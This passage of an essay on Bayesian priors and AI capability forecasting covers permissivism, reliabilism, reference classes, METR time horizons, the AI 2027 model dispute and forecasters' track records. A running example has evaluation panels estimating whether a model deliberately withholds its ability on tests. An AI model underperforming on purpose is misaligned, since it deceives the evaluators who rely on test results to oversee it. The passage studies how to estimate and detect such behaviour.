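Some philosophers object that a person's probabilities should match the objective chances. De Canson replies that this helps only if that person knows the chances. Observation can't determine the chances if they are more than a summary of what people have observed, and if they are only a summary, they contain no information about what nobody has observed.

Nobody has observed whether the panels' model withholds its ability, so on this argument 5% and 30% are equally rational, and so is 99.9%. De Canson calls the conclusion terrible and accepts that it amounts to scepticism about induction. A panel that cited her argument as support for its number would therefore be misleading. The argument also depends on the premise that reason warrants no particular probability for the unobserved. Huemer denies this, holding that we can rule out some starting points by reason alone.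 Even if the premise is true, people who commission a panel want an estimate that is likely to be accurate, which is a telic standard.

### Does permitted disagreement make belief arbitrary?

The strictest objective Bayesians hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational response. Philosophers call this view uniqueness and its denial permissivism. A permissivist can say that both panels responded rationally without having to say that Ira did.

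Roger White, who defends uniqueness, argued in 2005 that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Eagle illustrates the worry with someone who chose a graduate school for reasons unrelated to the truth. If she had gone elsewhere, she would have learned different standards and might now think the same evidence counts against a theory she accepts. Similarly, a member of the 5% panel may realise that she would have said 30% if her first job had been in a different laboratory. If she thinks both answers are rational, it is hard to see why she should stay at 5%.

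Eagle, citing Miriam Schoenfield, replies that adopting a set of standards involves regarding them as a good guide to the truth. By the 5% panel's standards, withholding is improbable, so a panel that gives it 30% is probably further from the truth. The 5% panel can regard the others as rational but unlucky in their training. It has no neutral position from which to compare the two sets of standards, so learning that the others are rational doesn't oblige it to give up its own.

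This explains why a panel may keep its number, but it doesn't help an official who receives both reports and shares neither panel's standards. It also doesn't justify a panel in ignoring where its standards came from. If most of its members used to work for the model's developer, and former employees have often underestimated the developer's models, that is evidence against the panel's number.

Another reply, associated with Thomas Kelly, starts from the philosopher William James's remark that inquiry has two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors. The goals conflict, because someone who believes nothing makes no errors but also learns nothing. People may reasonably weigh them differently, so one person may accept a hypothesis on evidence that leaves another undecided. This works well for yes-or-no beliefs, but it doesn't yet explain how the panels can rationally give different probabilities,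 since two people could both assign 80% to a hypothesis and still disagree about whether that is enough to believe it.

Richard Pettigrew's work on the risk of inaccuracy applies a similar idea to probabilities. His earlier argument, as De Canson describes it, favoured the principle of indifference. Someone who gives 99% to heads for a coin she knows nothing about risks being very inaccurate. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0001 if the coin lands heads but 0.98 if it lands tails. Giving 50% guarantees a score of 0.25, so it is the best choice for someone who wants her worst possible score to be as low as possible.

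Pettigrew later came to hold that rational people may differ in how much of this risk they accept, and so in their priors. A standard rule from decision theory shows how this could work. A person gives weight w to the best score she might get and 1 − w to the worst, then chooses the probability that minimises

w × best score + (1 − w) × worst score.

If the weight w is one half or less, she gives each possibility a probability of 50%. If w is higher, she gives one possibility a probability of w and the other 1 − w. A weight of 0.7 therefore leads to probabilities of 70% and 30%, and a weight of 0.95 leads to 95% and 5%.

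The panels' numbers could thus come from different attitudes to risk. But the rule treats the two possibilities alike, so a weight of 0.95 allows a panel to set the probability of withholding at either 95% or 5%. Boldness can explain why a panel has a strong opinion, but not why it favours one possibility over the other. Attitudes to risk are also meant to shape the ur-prior, so a panel that has already read the test results can't choose a new number because it feels bold. Finally, these are attitudes to the risk of being inaccurate, not the risk of harm. If a panel says 30% because a mistake could kill people, its reason has no bearing on whether the model withholds its ability.

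*Impermissive Bayesianism*, a paper in the journal *Erkenntnis*, also contends that White's 2005 arguments against permissivism fail. Uniqueness has its own difficulties. Eagle thinks it implausible that people can never reasonably disagree about the significance of a piece of evidence, and he thinks attempts to construct the uniquely rational prior have not gone well. Some defenders of uniqueness answer that this prior exists but is not generally available to us. If so, the panels would know that at least one of them was wrong, but might be unable to find out which.

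Before accusing each other of irrationality, the panels should check that they have the same evidence. The economist John Harsanyi held that differences in probabilities should always come from differences in information. Stewart and Sterkenburg discuss a theorem by Robert Aumann that shows how strong this assumption is. Suppose two people started from the same prior and their present probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on. The two probabilities must then be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. So if the panels started from the same ur-prior and update correctly, they can't announce 5% and 30%, take in each other's number, and keep their own. If they do, either they started from different priors or somebody has made a mistake, and the theorem can't show which. The economist Stephen Morris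 surveyed the arguments for a shared prior and found none of them compelling.

### Must an opinion have the right origin?

So far the critics have asked where a prior came from and whether that origin is respectable. Charles Sanders Peirce thought this was often the wrong question. As Stewart and Sterkenburg explain, he held that inquiry begins with doubt and ends when an opinion is settled. The doubt has to be real, and phrasing a statement as a question doesn't create it. Once the doubt is gone, he thought, it is pointless to justify the opinion further.

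The philosopher Isaac Levi developed this into a general argument against what he called "pedigree epistemology", the practice of judging present beliefs by their origins. Levi held that a person's settled beliefs determine what she regards as seriously possible. To question them all at once, she would have to judge them from a point of view she doesn't hold. She can still revise any of them, but she has to justify the revision as an improvement that adds valuable information or reduces the risk of error. Levi applied this view to probabilities as well as to full beliefs.

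On this view, neither panel has to explain how it arrived at its number, but both need good reasons to change it. Suppose an official wants a single figure, and somebody proposes 17.5%, halfway between the two. Each panel would have to explain how moving there improves its opinion, and the official's convenience doesn't show that it does. New evidence would be a better reason to move. If a check that would expose a withholding model half the time finds nothing, the panels should move to about 2.6% and 18%. Each change is justified, although the panels still disagree.

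Peirce didn't extend this tolerance to probabilities, which he thought must express facts. In one of his examples, there are statistics on Englishmen who go to Madeira and on people with tuberculosis who go there, but none on Englishmen with tuberculosis who go there. He concluded that the probability of such a man surviving his first year there was unknown, and that we don't know what to believe. An evaluator might have records of one developer's models and of models that can recognise a test, but none of models that fit both descriptions. Peirce would probably have rejected both 5% and 30%. Stewart and Sterkenburg point out that Peirce is himself demanding a pedigree here, because he condemns an opinion for lacking a basis in statistics.

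They argue that dropping the demand entirely would also undermine two popular replies to the complaint that Bayesian science is merely subjective, because both replies judge opinions by their origins. Harsanyi's reply is that rational people start from the same prior, so anyone whose present opinions couldn't have come from that prior is unjustified. The other is that shared evidence will eventually bring people to agree. Anyone who uses the convergence theorems to show that rational people *must* agree in the end has to criticise those whose priors don't meet the theorems' conditions.

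Suppose a third panel gives withholding a probability of zero, so that conditionalizing on evidence can never raise it. The objection that the panel should have started higher is a complaint about pedigree, so Levi could say only that the panel may later find good reason to treat withholding as a serious possibility. Stewart and Sterkenburg conclude that anyone who gives up pedigree, which they don't recommend, has to rethink how much objectivity subjective probability can offer.

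Colin Howson, in his solution to the problem of induction, likewise evaluates how people revise their opinions rather than the opinions themselves. He compares Bayesian reasoning to deductive logic, which we use to work out what follows from our premises, not to assess the premises. On this view, a panel's prior is a premise, and the panel has reasoned well if it updates correctly. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, argues that this solution fails by its own standards, because nobody can justify conditionalization as a rule for updating without also justifying the priors.

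One of Beddor's results supports the same conclusion. If Ira starts with backwards opinions about emeralds and lives in a world like ours, conditionalizing will make him steadily less accurate. He would do better to update as if he had started with a sensible prior. So whether conditionalizing from one's own prior is a good policy depends partly on how good that prior is.

### Priors that track the world

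Beddor's own answer adapts reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it tends to be true across relevantly similar situations. An opinion such as "30% likely" isn't true or false, so he replaces truth with accuracy. If someone gives a hypothesis probability c, and T is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, then

accuracy = 1 − (T − c)².

This is the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. The *reliability* of a prior is its average accuracy over all relevantly similar situations. Beddor proposes that an ur-prior is justified only if its reliability is high enough.

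Suppose for now that the panels held their opinions before seeing any evidence. The 5% panel's accuracy is 0.9975 if the model doesn't withhold its ability and 0.0975 if it does. The 30% panel's accuracy is 0.91 and 0.51 in the same two cases. The panels' reliability depends on how often models withhold an ability in similar situations.

| Share of similar situations with withholding | Reliability of 5% | Reliability of 30% |
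|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.998 | 0.910 |
| 10% | 0.908 | 0.870 |
| 17.5% | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| 25% | 0.773 | 0.810 |

If we call the share f, the reliability of a probability c works out as

1 − f(1 − f) − (c − f)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals f. So the most reliable probability for a hypothesis is the share of similar situations in which it is true.

Beddor proves more generally that, for any finite set of situations and a large family of accuracy measures, the most reliable prior over the set gives every situation in it equal probability and everything outside it zero. He points out that this restores a limited principle of indifference, which gives equal weight to the situations that really are similar to ours. Ira's prior fails because in almost all of those situations the moon isn't made of cheese. The proof assumes that we can count situations one by one,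 so it doesn't show how to weigh an infinite range of them.

How much disagreement this allows depends on the threshold. Beddor suggests that it is the highest reliability the person can achieve. Two equally capable panels could then both be justified only if they were equally reliable, which for priors of 5% and 30% happens when the share is exactly 17.5%. A less capable panel would have a lower threshold, so both might pass. A fixed threshold of 0.85 would allow both priors at a share of 10% and neither at 17.5%.

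The panels' numbers already take evidence into account. Beddor counts such an opinion as justified if it comes from a justified prior through a sufficiently reliable way of updating. If two detectives with the same evidence both conclude that the butler did it, but one decided by tossing a coin, only the other is justified. So a panel could start from an excellent prior and still reach an unjustified 5% because it misread the test results.

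### The deceived panel

In the best-known objection to reliabilism, two imaginary people, whom Beddor calls Gwen and Ben, reason identically. Both believe that the world is roughly as it appears. Gwen is right, but a demon systematically deceives Ben. On the simplest version of reliabilism, Gwen's belief is justified and Ben's isn't, although neither of them could notice anything that distinguishes their situations.

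Evaluators could be in a similar position. Suppose two panels use the same methods, see the same reports and both arrive at a prior of 5%. The first panel is testing models from a developer whose training hardly ever produces withholding, so its prior is reliable. The second panel's prior is unreliable because its models come from a developer whose training often produces withholding, though nobody has discovered this.

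Beddor mentions two ways to respond to the case of Ben but doesn't choose between them. One is to say that Ben's beliefs are unjustified but that he isn't to blame for them. This seems right for the deceived panel too, since its members weren't careless but their 5% is still a bad number to rely on. The other response is to test beliefs against *normal* circumstances, which contain no demons, so that Ben's beliefs count as justified. This would be risky for AI models, because if normal circumstances are those in which models do their best on tests, a low prior for withholding would count as justified even for a panel whose models routinely withhold.

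The objection also works in reverse. Suppose a friendly demon makes the moon out of cheese to match Ira's prior, and would have done so in any similar situation. Ira's prior is then reliable through no merit of his own. Likewise, a panel that picked 30% because it liked the number would have a reliable prior if models happened to withhold an ability in 30% of similar situations.

All of this assumes that we know which situations count as similar. Suppose that a model withholds in one of 20 situations, and that this one is among the six in which the model can recognise a test. The share with withholding is 5% of the 20 and about 17% of the six. Suppose we then add to the six another four situations from outside the 20, in which a test-aware model is also under pressure to hide its ability. If two of these four involve withholding, the share in the new set of ten is 30%, and each panel's number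 is perfectly reliable for one of these sets.

Beddor's main suggestions are that the relevant situations are those closest to the actual one, or those with normal conditions for forming beliefs. Neither settles the dispute. If only situations with this very model are close enough, the model presumably withholds its ability in all of them or in none. The most reliable prior would then be 100% or 0%, and having a reliable prior would mean guessing correctly. If situations with somewhat different models also count, someone has to decide how different those models can be.

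### Could an evaluator know that her prior is reliable?

Reliabilists don't require people to know that their beliefs are reliable. Beddor stresses that reliability is a fact about the outside world, which nobody can discover by reflection alone. A panel's prior might therefore be justified even if the panel can't show that it is. This may be acceptable in a theory of justification, but a panel that has to persuade others needs evidence of its reliability.

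Trusting an instrument's readings doesn't provide evidence that the instrument is reliable. Beddor discusses Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, concludes that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and notes that the gauge was right again. By the end of the week the gauge has a perfect record, but she has never compared it with anything else. According to Beddor, Roxanne isn't conditionalizing. Her only evidence is the readings, so her confidence in the gauge should be whatever her prior implied given those readings.

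A panel would make the same mistake if it used a check for withholding on five models, got five clean results and concluded that the check works. Suppose the panel gives a 50% chance that the check works perfectly and a 50% chance that it is broken and always gives a clean result. Suppose it also gives each model an independent 5% chance of withholding an ability. A working check would then have a 0.95^5, or about 77%, chance of giving five clean results, while a broken one would be certain to give them. The panel's confidence that the check works should therefore fall slightly, from 50% to about 44%.

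To learn more, the panel needs cases where it can find out the truth another way. Past forecasts with known outcomes would help, and so would positive controls, which here are models deliberately trained to withhold an ability. The panel would still have to judge whether a model that came to withhold an ability without anyone intending it would behave the same way.

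## How do forecasters choose a starting probability for a capability not yet seen?

Forecasters need a working prior even though philosophers disagree about ur-priors. They usually get one by counting how often something similar has happened, by starting with a low chance of success per year and lowering it as failures accumulate, or by extending a trend. Counting makes sense if the cases are alike. A low yearly chance fits the history of ambitious research projects, most of which took decades. A trend that has held for years may well hold a little longer.

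### Counting similar cases

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how likely a new model is to break into a simulated network that its predecessor could not break into. The new model fits two groups in her records. Of 20 earlier models whose predecessors had completely failed a hacking test, 5 passed it, which suggests a starting probability of 25%. Of the developer's last eight flagship models, six passed the hardest hacking test of their day, which suggests 75%.

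Forecasters call the group of past cases they base a probability on a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is the reference class problem. Hájek explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when we can classify a proposition in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for frequentists, who identify probabilities with frequencies, and many consider it fatal to frequentism. Hájek argues that the other main accounts of probability, including subjectivism, face versions of it too. An evaluator who reports 50% as her personal opinion still has to decide which past cases should have influenced it.

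The forecaster could look only at models in both groups, meaning this developer's flagship models whose predecessors failed completely. That uses more of what she knows, but there may be only two such models, which is hardly enough to support any percentage.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once, though they can't solve it for a single case. A bank with a million borrowers could benefit from these tools, but an evaluator who judges a few new models a year probably couldn't.

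It also helps to know what produces the outcomes. One forum commenter gives the example of share prices. If we think they move at random, past cases help us estimate how much a price will swing, and it matters much less which companies we count as similar. In the hacking case, the evaluator would want to know why the old model failed. If it kept losing track of long attacks and the new one doesn't, she has reason to look at how other models did after overcoming that weakness.

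Published forecasts also depend on the choice of reference class. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated how likely the first year of AI research was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He gets about 1 in 170 if AGI is like a notable mathematical conjecture. If it is like the ambitious technologies that scientific fields have set out to build, he gets 1 in 300 on a conservative reading of the history and 1 in 50 on an optimistic one, a sixfold difference within the same class.

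### When nothing similar has happened

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class and that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of its probability. They don't mind academics or companies making such estimates. Their concern is legitimacy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification. A forecaster who influences that government should therefore be able to explain her estimate to a sceptic. They know of only three ways to do that, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

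A forecaster could start from past cases. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. She could instead derive the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids, because scientists can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics. Or she could rely on her own judgement, but judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

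Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that track records can show who is skilled at forecasting rare events, and so whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of earning the better Brier score. The number is so large partly because the two forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough. That is still far more than anyone answers, so a weaker form of their point holds.

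An employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replied that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a forecast without a number when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk.

Numbers also let people find each other's mistakes, and the employee's own example contains one. A sceptic gives an AI catastrophe one chance in a million and a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. After such an attack, the sceptic raises the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures are incoherent because the attack and the catastrophe together can't be more probable than the catastrophe alone. The sceptic could therefore move to at most one in a million divided by 1%, or one in 10,000. If the sceptic had said "negligible" beforehand and "more worrying" afterwards, nobody could have noticed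 the mistake.

A reader of the essay commented that the uncertainty should count against its authors too. The reader argued that if the forecasts are that unreliable, it is hard to see how the authors can be confident that restrictions would do harm, and that policies ought to be helpful on balance even if the risk is high.

Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AGI while accepting that it is in a real sense unprecedented. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, allows that subjective expert assessments may be the best evidence available, but points out that policymakers can ask experts for things other than probabilities.

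These are good reasons to keep making estimates, but they don't show why a sceptic should accept 3% rather than 0.38%, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor asked for.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can usefully forecast capability milestones such as benchmark scores, because success at predicting earlier milestones would be evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But they worry that a question precise enough to score may be too narrow to matter. When they wrote, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

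### Starting low and counting failures

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and asks what we should expect after a run of failures. This method doesn't require any single past case to resemble AGI closely.

The method generalises a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Laplace applied the principle of indifference to the possible values of the daily chance of sunrise, which gives the Beta(1, 1) prior from the example of 520 failures. Davidson's main change is to let the second parameter be larger than 1.

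With a Beta(1, b) prior, the chance of success after n failures is 1/(n + 1 + b). Before the first trial n is 0, so the first-trial probability, f, is 1/(1 + b). That means 1 + b equals 1/f, and substituting it gives

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (1/f + n).

Davidson counts 64 years without AGI, starting in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth. Laplace's rule sets f, the probability of success in the first year, at 1/2, which gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the year after those 64. With f = 1/300, the chance is 1/364.

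To cover 16 years, we multiply the chances of failure in each. Under Laplace's rule this is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because every other number cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore 16/81, or about 20%. The same steps with f = 1/300 give 16/379, or about 4.2%. In general, the chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1).

Both results match the figures Davidson gives for AGI by 2036. (The product he prints for Laplace's rule includes one year too many, ending at 81/82, but the rounded result is the same.) Both calculations use the same evidence, so the difference between 20% and 4% comes entirely from f.

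Davidson rejects Laplace's value because, with one-year trials, it implies a 50% chance that AI research would succeed in its first year and a 91% chance that it would succeed within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It falls to 83% if each trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month.

If forecasters choose f, the probability of success on the first trial, to fit the history of past projects, the forecast doesn't depend on whether they count trials by year or by month. Suppose past projects suggest a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years. Then f is 1/181 for yearly trials and 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give about a 5.3% chance of success in the first ten years.

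The history has to come from reference classes, and Davidson uses four. The table lists his values for f with yearly trials and the chance of AGI each implies over his 16-year window.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance in the 16-year window | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative); 1/50 (optimistic) | At least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
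| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, he lists 11 successes that took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failures, which his conservative figure tries to correct for. He uses the technologies of 2020 to check the method. If applying the same f to all of them predicted very many transformative inventions within a decade, f would be too high. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he thinks they have the least in common with AGI.

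He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. He calls all the arguments for it fairly weak and says people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, but he didn't work out what values of f they would support.

Davidson also notes that decades of failure are not strong evidence for a very low probability. After 64 failures, someone who started with f close to 1 would still give AGI about a 20% chance over the 16 years. That is the highest figure the formula allows after so many failures, and a lower one requires a lower f. Anyone who gives a figure under 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds of years. With f = 1/300, the failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364,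 so nearly all of the pessimism comes from the initial choice of f.

One critic objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Davidson replies that the trials needn't be real, because only the resulting probability distribution over how long AGI might take matters. He argues that his method can produce a wide enough variety of these distributions. As a check, he compared it with a model in which AGI requires several steps in order. The yearly probabilities of AGI from the two models differed at first, but after a few decades they were within a factor of two of each other.

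The formula has a more serious problem when an evaluator applies it to successive AI models. Suppose she initially gave each new model a 1 in 20 chance of having some ability, and ten models have since failed to show it. The formula gives the next model a 1 in 30 chance. Her estimate falls with every failure, although each model is more capable than the last and the real chance is probably rising.

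Davidson partly deals with this by defining a trial in terms other than years. A trial can be a small percentage increase in the total amount of AI research done, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. When these grow quickly, many trials fit into a few years, and his central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 8% with research and to 15% with computing power. He deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already are and how fast they are improving, though he recognises that some people consider these the most important evidence. He meant his percentages as a prior to update on such evidence, and they are not a guide to what to expect now.

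### Extending a trend

Forecasters who extrapolate trends start from the evidence that Davidson left out. For general software and research ability, they most often use METR's time horizons. A METR researcher wrote in January 2026 that the most important results of the original study were that the time horizon doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and that it would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030 if the trend continued.

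A forecaster who is sure that growth is exponential still has to decide how far back to look when estimating the growth rate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4.8 hours, so reaching 167 hours would take 5.1 more doublings. Those would take three years at seven months per doubling, but 20 months at four months per doubling, roughly the pace in METR's more recent data.

The shape of the curve may matter even more. A reanalysis of METR's data, posted on a forum in February 2026, used a model from educational testing that treats AI systems as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. METR treats all tasks that take people the same time as equally hard, but the reanalysis let their difficulty vary. It found that a task one standard deviation harder than the average for its length was as hard as an average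 task nearly five times as long.

The author then fitted four curves for how ability changes with a system's release date:

- a straight line, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially
- a quadratic curve, which makes it grow faster than exponentially
- a power law, which could bend either way but also came out faster than exponential
- a saturating curve, which levels off

All four fitted curves had a Brier score of 0.067. The author also added up the log probabilities each curve gave to results left out of the fit, and the totals were within about six points of each other. The author concluded that the prior matters a lot, because the curves fit past results about equally well but make very different forecasts. The saturating curve almost never reaches a one-month horizon, while the others eventually reach any horizon.

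The author treated the fits as equally good, although the best and worst scores differed by six points. If the scores were exact, that gap would mean the best curve made the data about 400 times as probable as the worst, but the scores are estimates with standard errors. A bigger weakness is that leaving out individual results mostly tests how well a curve fills gaps within the period already observed. Fitting the curves to older systems and scoring them on newer ones would be more informative, since forecasters care about what comes next.

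New measurements should eventually show which curve fits better, if they are precise enough. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, on both sides of the one-month mark that the saturating curve almost never reaches.

The statistical model also needed priors, such as one for how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. The author let two AI coding tools, Codex and Claude Code, choose them and thought the results looked reasonable.

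A METR researcher replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and that most of the curves wouldn't fit the earlier years well. He guessed that the straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would fit the whole period best. This is the right kind of reply, because a longer record can distinguish between curves that fit a short record about equally well.

The author refitted all four curves to the combined data, and the gap between them shrank to about three points, with a Brier score of about 0.064. So the extra years didn't narrow the choice as METR's researcher expected. The trend has a visible kink in 2024, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve of any shape. A line that bends there might do better, but the author didn't try one and thought it was probably preferable to use only the newer data anyway. That is a judgement about which part of the past is relevant,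 much like Davidson's choice of 1956 as a starting point.

Even large disagreements about current ability may affect the forecast much less than the choice of curve does. In the reanalysis, two reasonable definitions of an 80% time horizon give values about ten times apart. With equal weight on the quadratic curve and the power law, switching definitions moves the average forecast date for a 125-year horizon only from June 2030 to April 2031.

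### The dispute over AI 2027

The 125-year figure in the reanalysis comes from the AI Futures Project, which uses time horizons to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. In 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a short story about the near future of AI, with a forecasting model to support its dates. The model gave considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model's 300 or so lines of code. The critic, a computational physicist, found the arguments for the faster-than-exponential curve conceptually flawed and complained that even the supposedly exponential alternative wasn't exponential. Other objections were that the projections ignored important variables and that a more elaborate version of the model was worse than the simple one.

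The forecast depends heavily on whether doubling times stay constant or shrink. Suppose the horizon is now 5 hours and the next doubling will take four months. A horizon of 125 working years, or about 250,000 hours, is 15.6 doublings away. Reaching it would take about 62 months if every doubling takes four months, but about 32 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

Now suppose the horizon is really only 5 minutes. The exponential forecast moves back by two years, but the faster one moves back by less than four months. With doublings that keep shrinking by 10%, infinitely many of them take only

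4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date wherever it starts. Better measurements of today's models would barely change such a forecast. A forecaster who chooses this curve has settled most of the answer before looking at them.

Some readers accepted the criticism but still defended using the model. *The practical value of flawed models* praises titotal's work and notes that much of it targets the unjustified growth curve. Its author had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero while trying out the code, because it looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that much of the dispute is over how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places.

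The AI Futures team conceded that the model behind the dates in *AI 2027* was imperfect but called it the "least bad" one available. They said publishing it showed people where the dates came from and gave others something to criticise and improve. titotal wanted models to have strong conceptual justification, or to be validated against existing data, before anyone based decisions on them. A commenter asked whether any model of AI timelines met that standard and, if none did, how people were supposed to decide.

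Even the best available forecasting model can deserve little confidence. Someone who has to act could use it as one of several models and give weight to dates well outside the range it predicts.

Eli Lifland of AI Futures released an updated model on 8 June 2025, when titotal had written most of the critique but not yet published it. titotal thought the update answered some of the objections but not most of them. The central objection still applied in January 2026, when the METR researcher wrote that the AI Futures model was still highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential the growth would be. Changing a single parameter could move the predicted arrival of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there was little data for estimating that parameter.

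The researcher did think there was a good argument that growth would become faster than exponential at some point. AGI could presumably complete tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. But the argument doesn't establish when this change would begin. If it begins only after AI has automated coding, an exponential forecast could still be right about when coding is automated.

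## Have forecasters' expectations about AI capabilities been reliable?

If a prior can be justified by its accuracy in similar cases, as reliabilists hold, we should look at forecasters' track records. The probabilities they publish are working priors, already shaped by evidence, so we can't determine from a track record alone whether an error came from the forecaster's initial prior or from how she interpreted the evidence. For example, if she gives a new model a 10% chance of passing a test and it passes, her initial prior may have been too low, or it may have been sensible and she misread the scores of earlier models.

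### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems later achieved on four benchmarks.

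| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected less progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On average, the experts gave the four outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities together would make the combined result about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models would improve, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed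 on all of them. If we count them as a single surprise and use the average probabilities, the ratio is only about 2.5.

The climate questions give another reason not to rank the experts above the superforecasters. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

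Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

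### A panel that answers every month

The institute has since set up a standing panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the questions too.

In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score any model would achieve on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, so a model reached the level expected for 2030 almost immediately. Forecasts varied widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

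The benchmark regularly changes its problems, and models may do worse on later sets, although the institute says the question can't now resolve below 33%. The set was also small. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems and that the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain some of it, because the forecast was for the best score of any model and many models take the test.

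The panel's forecasts of time horizons look low too. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts' median implies that the record will double about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If it doubles every four months, as it has more recently, it will reach about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

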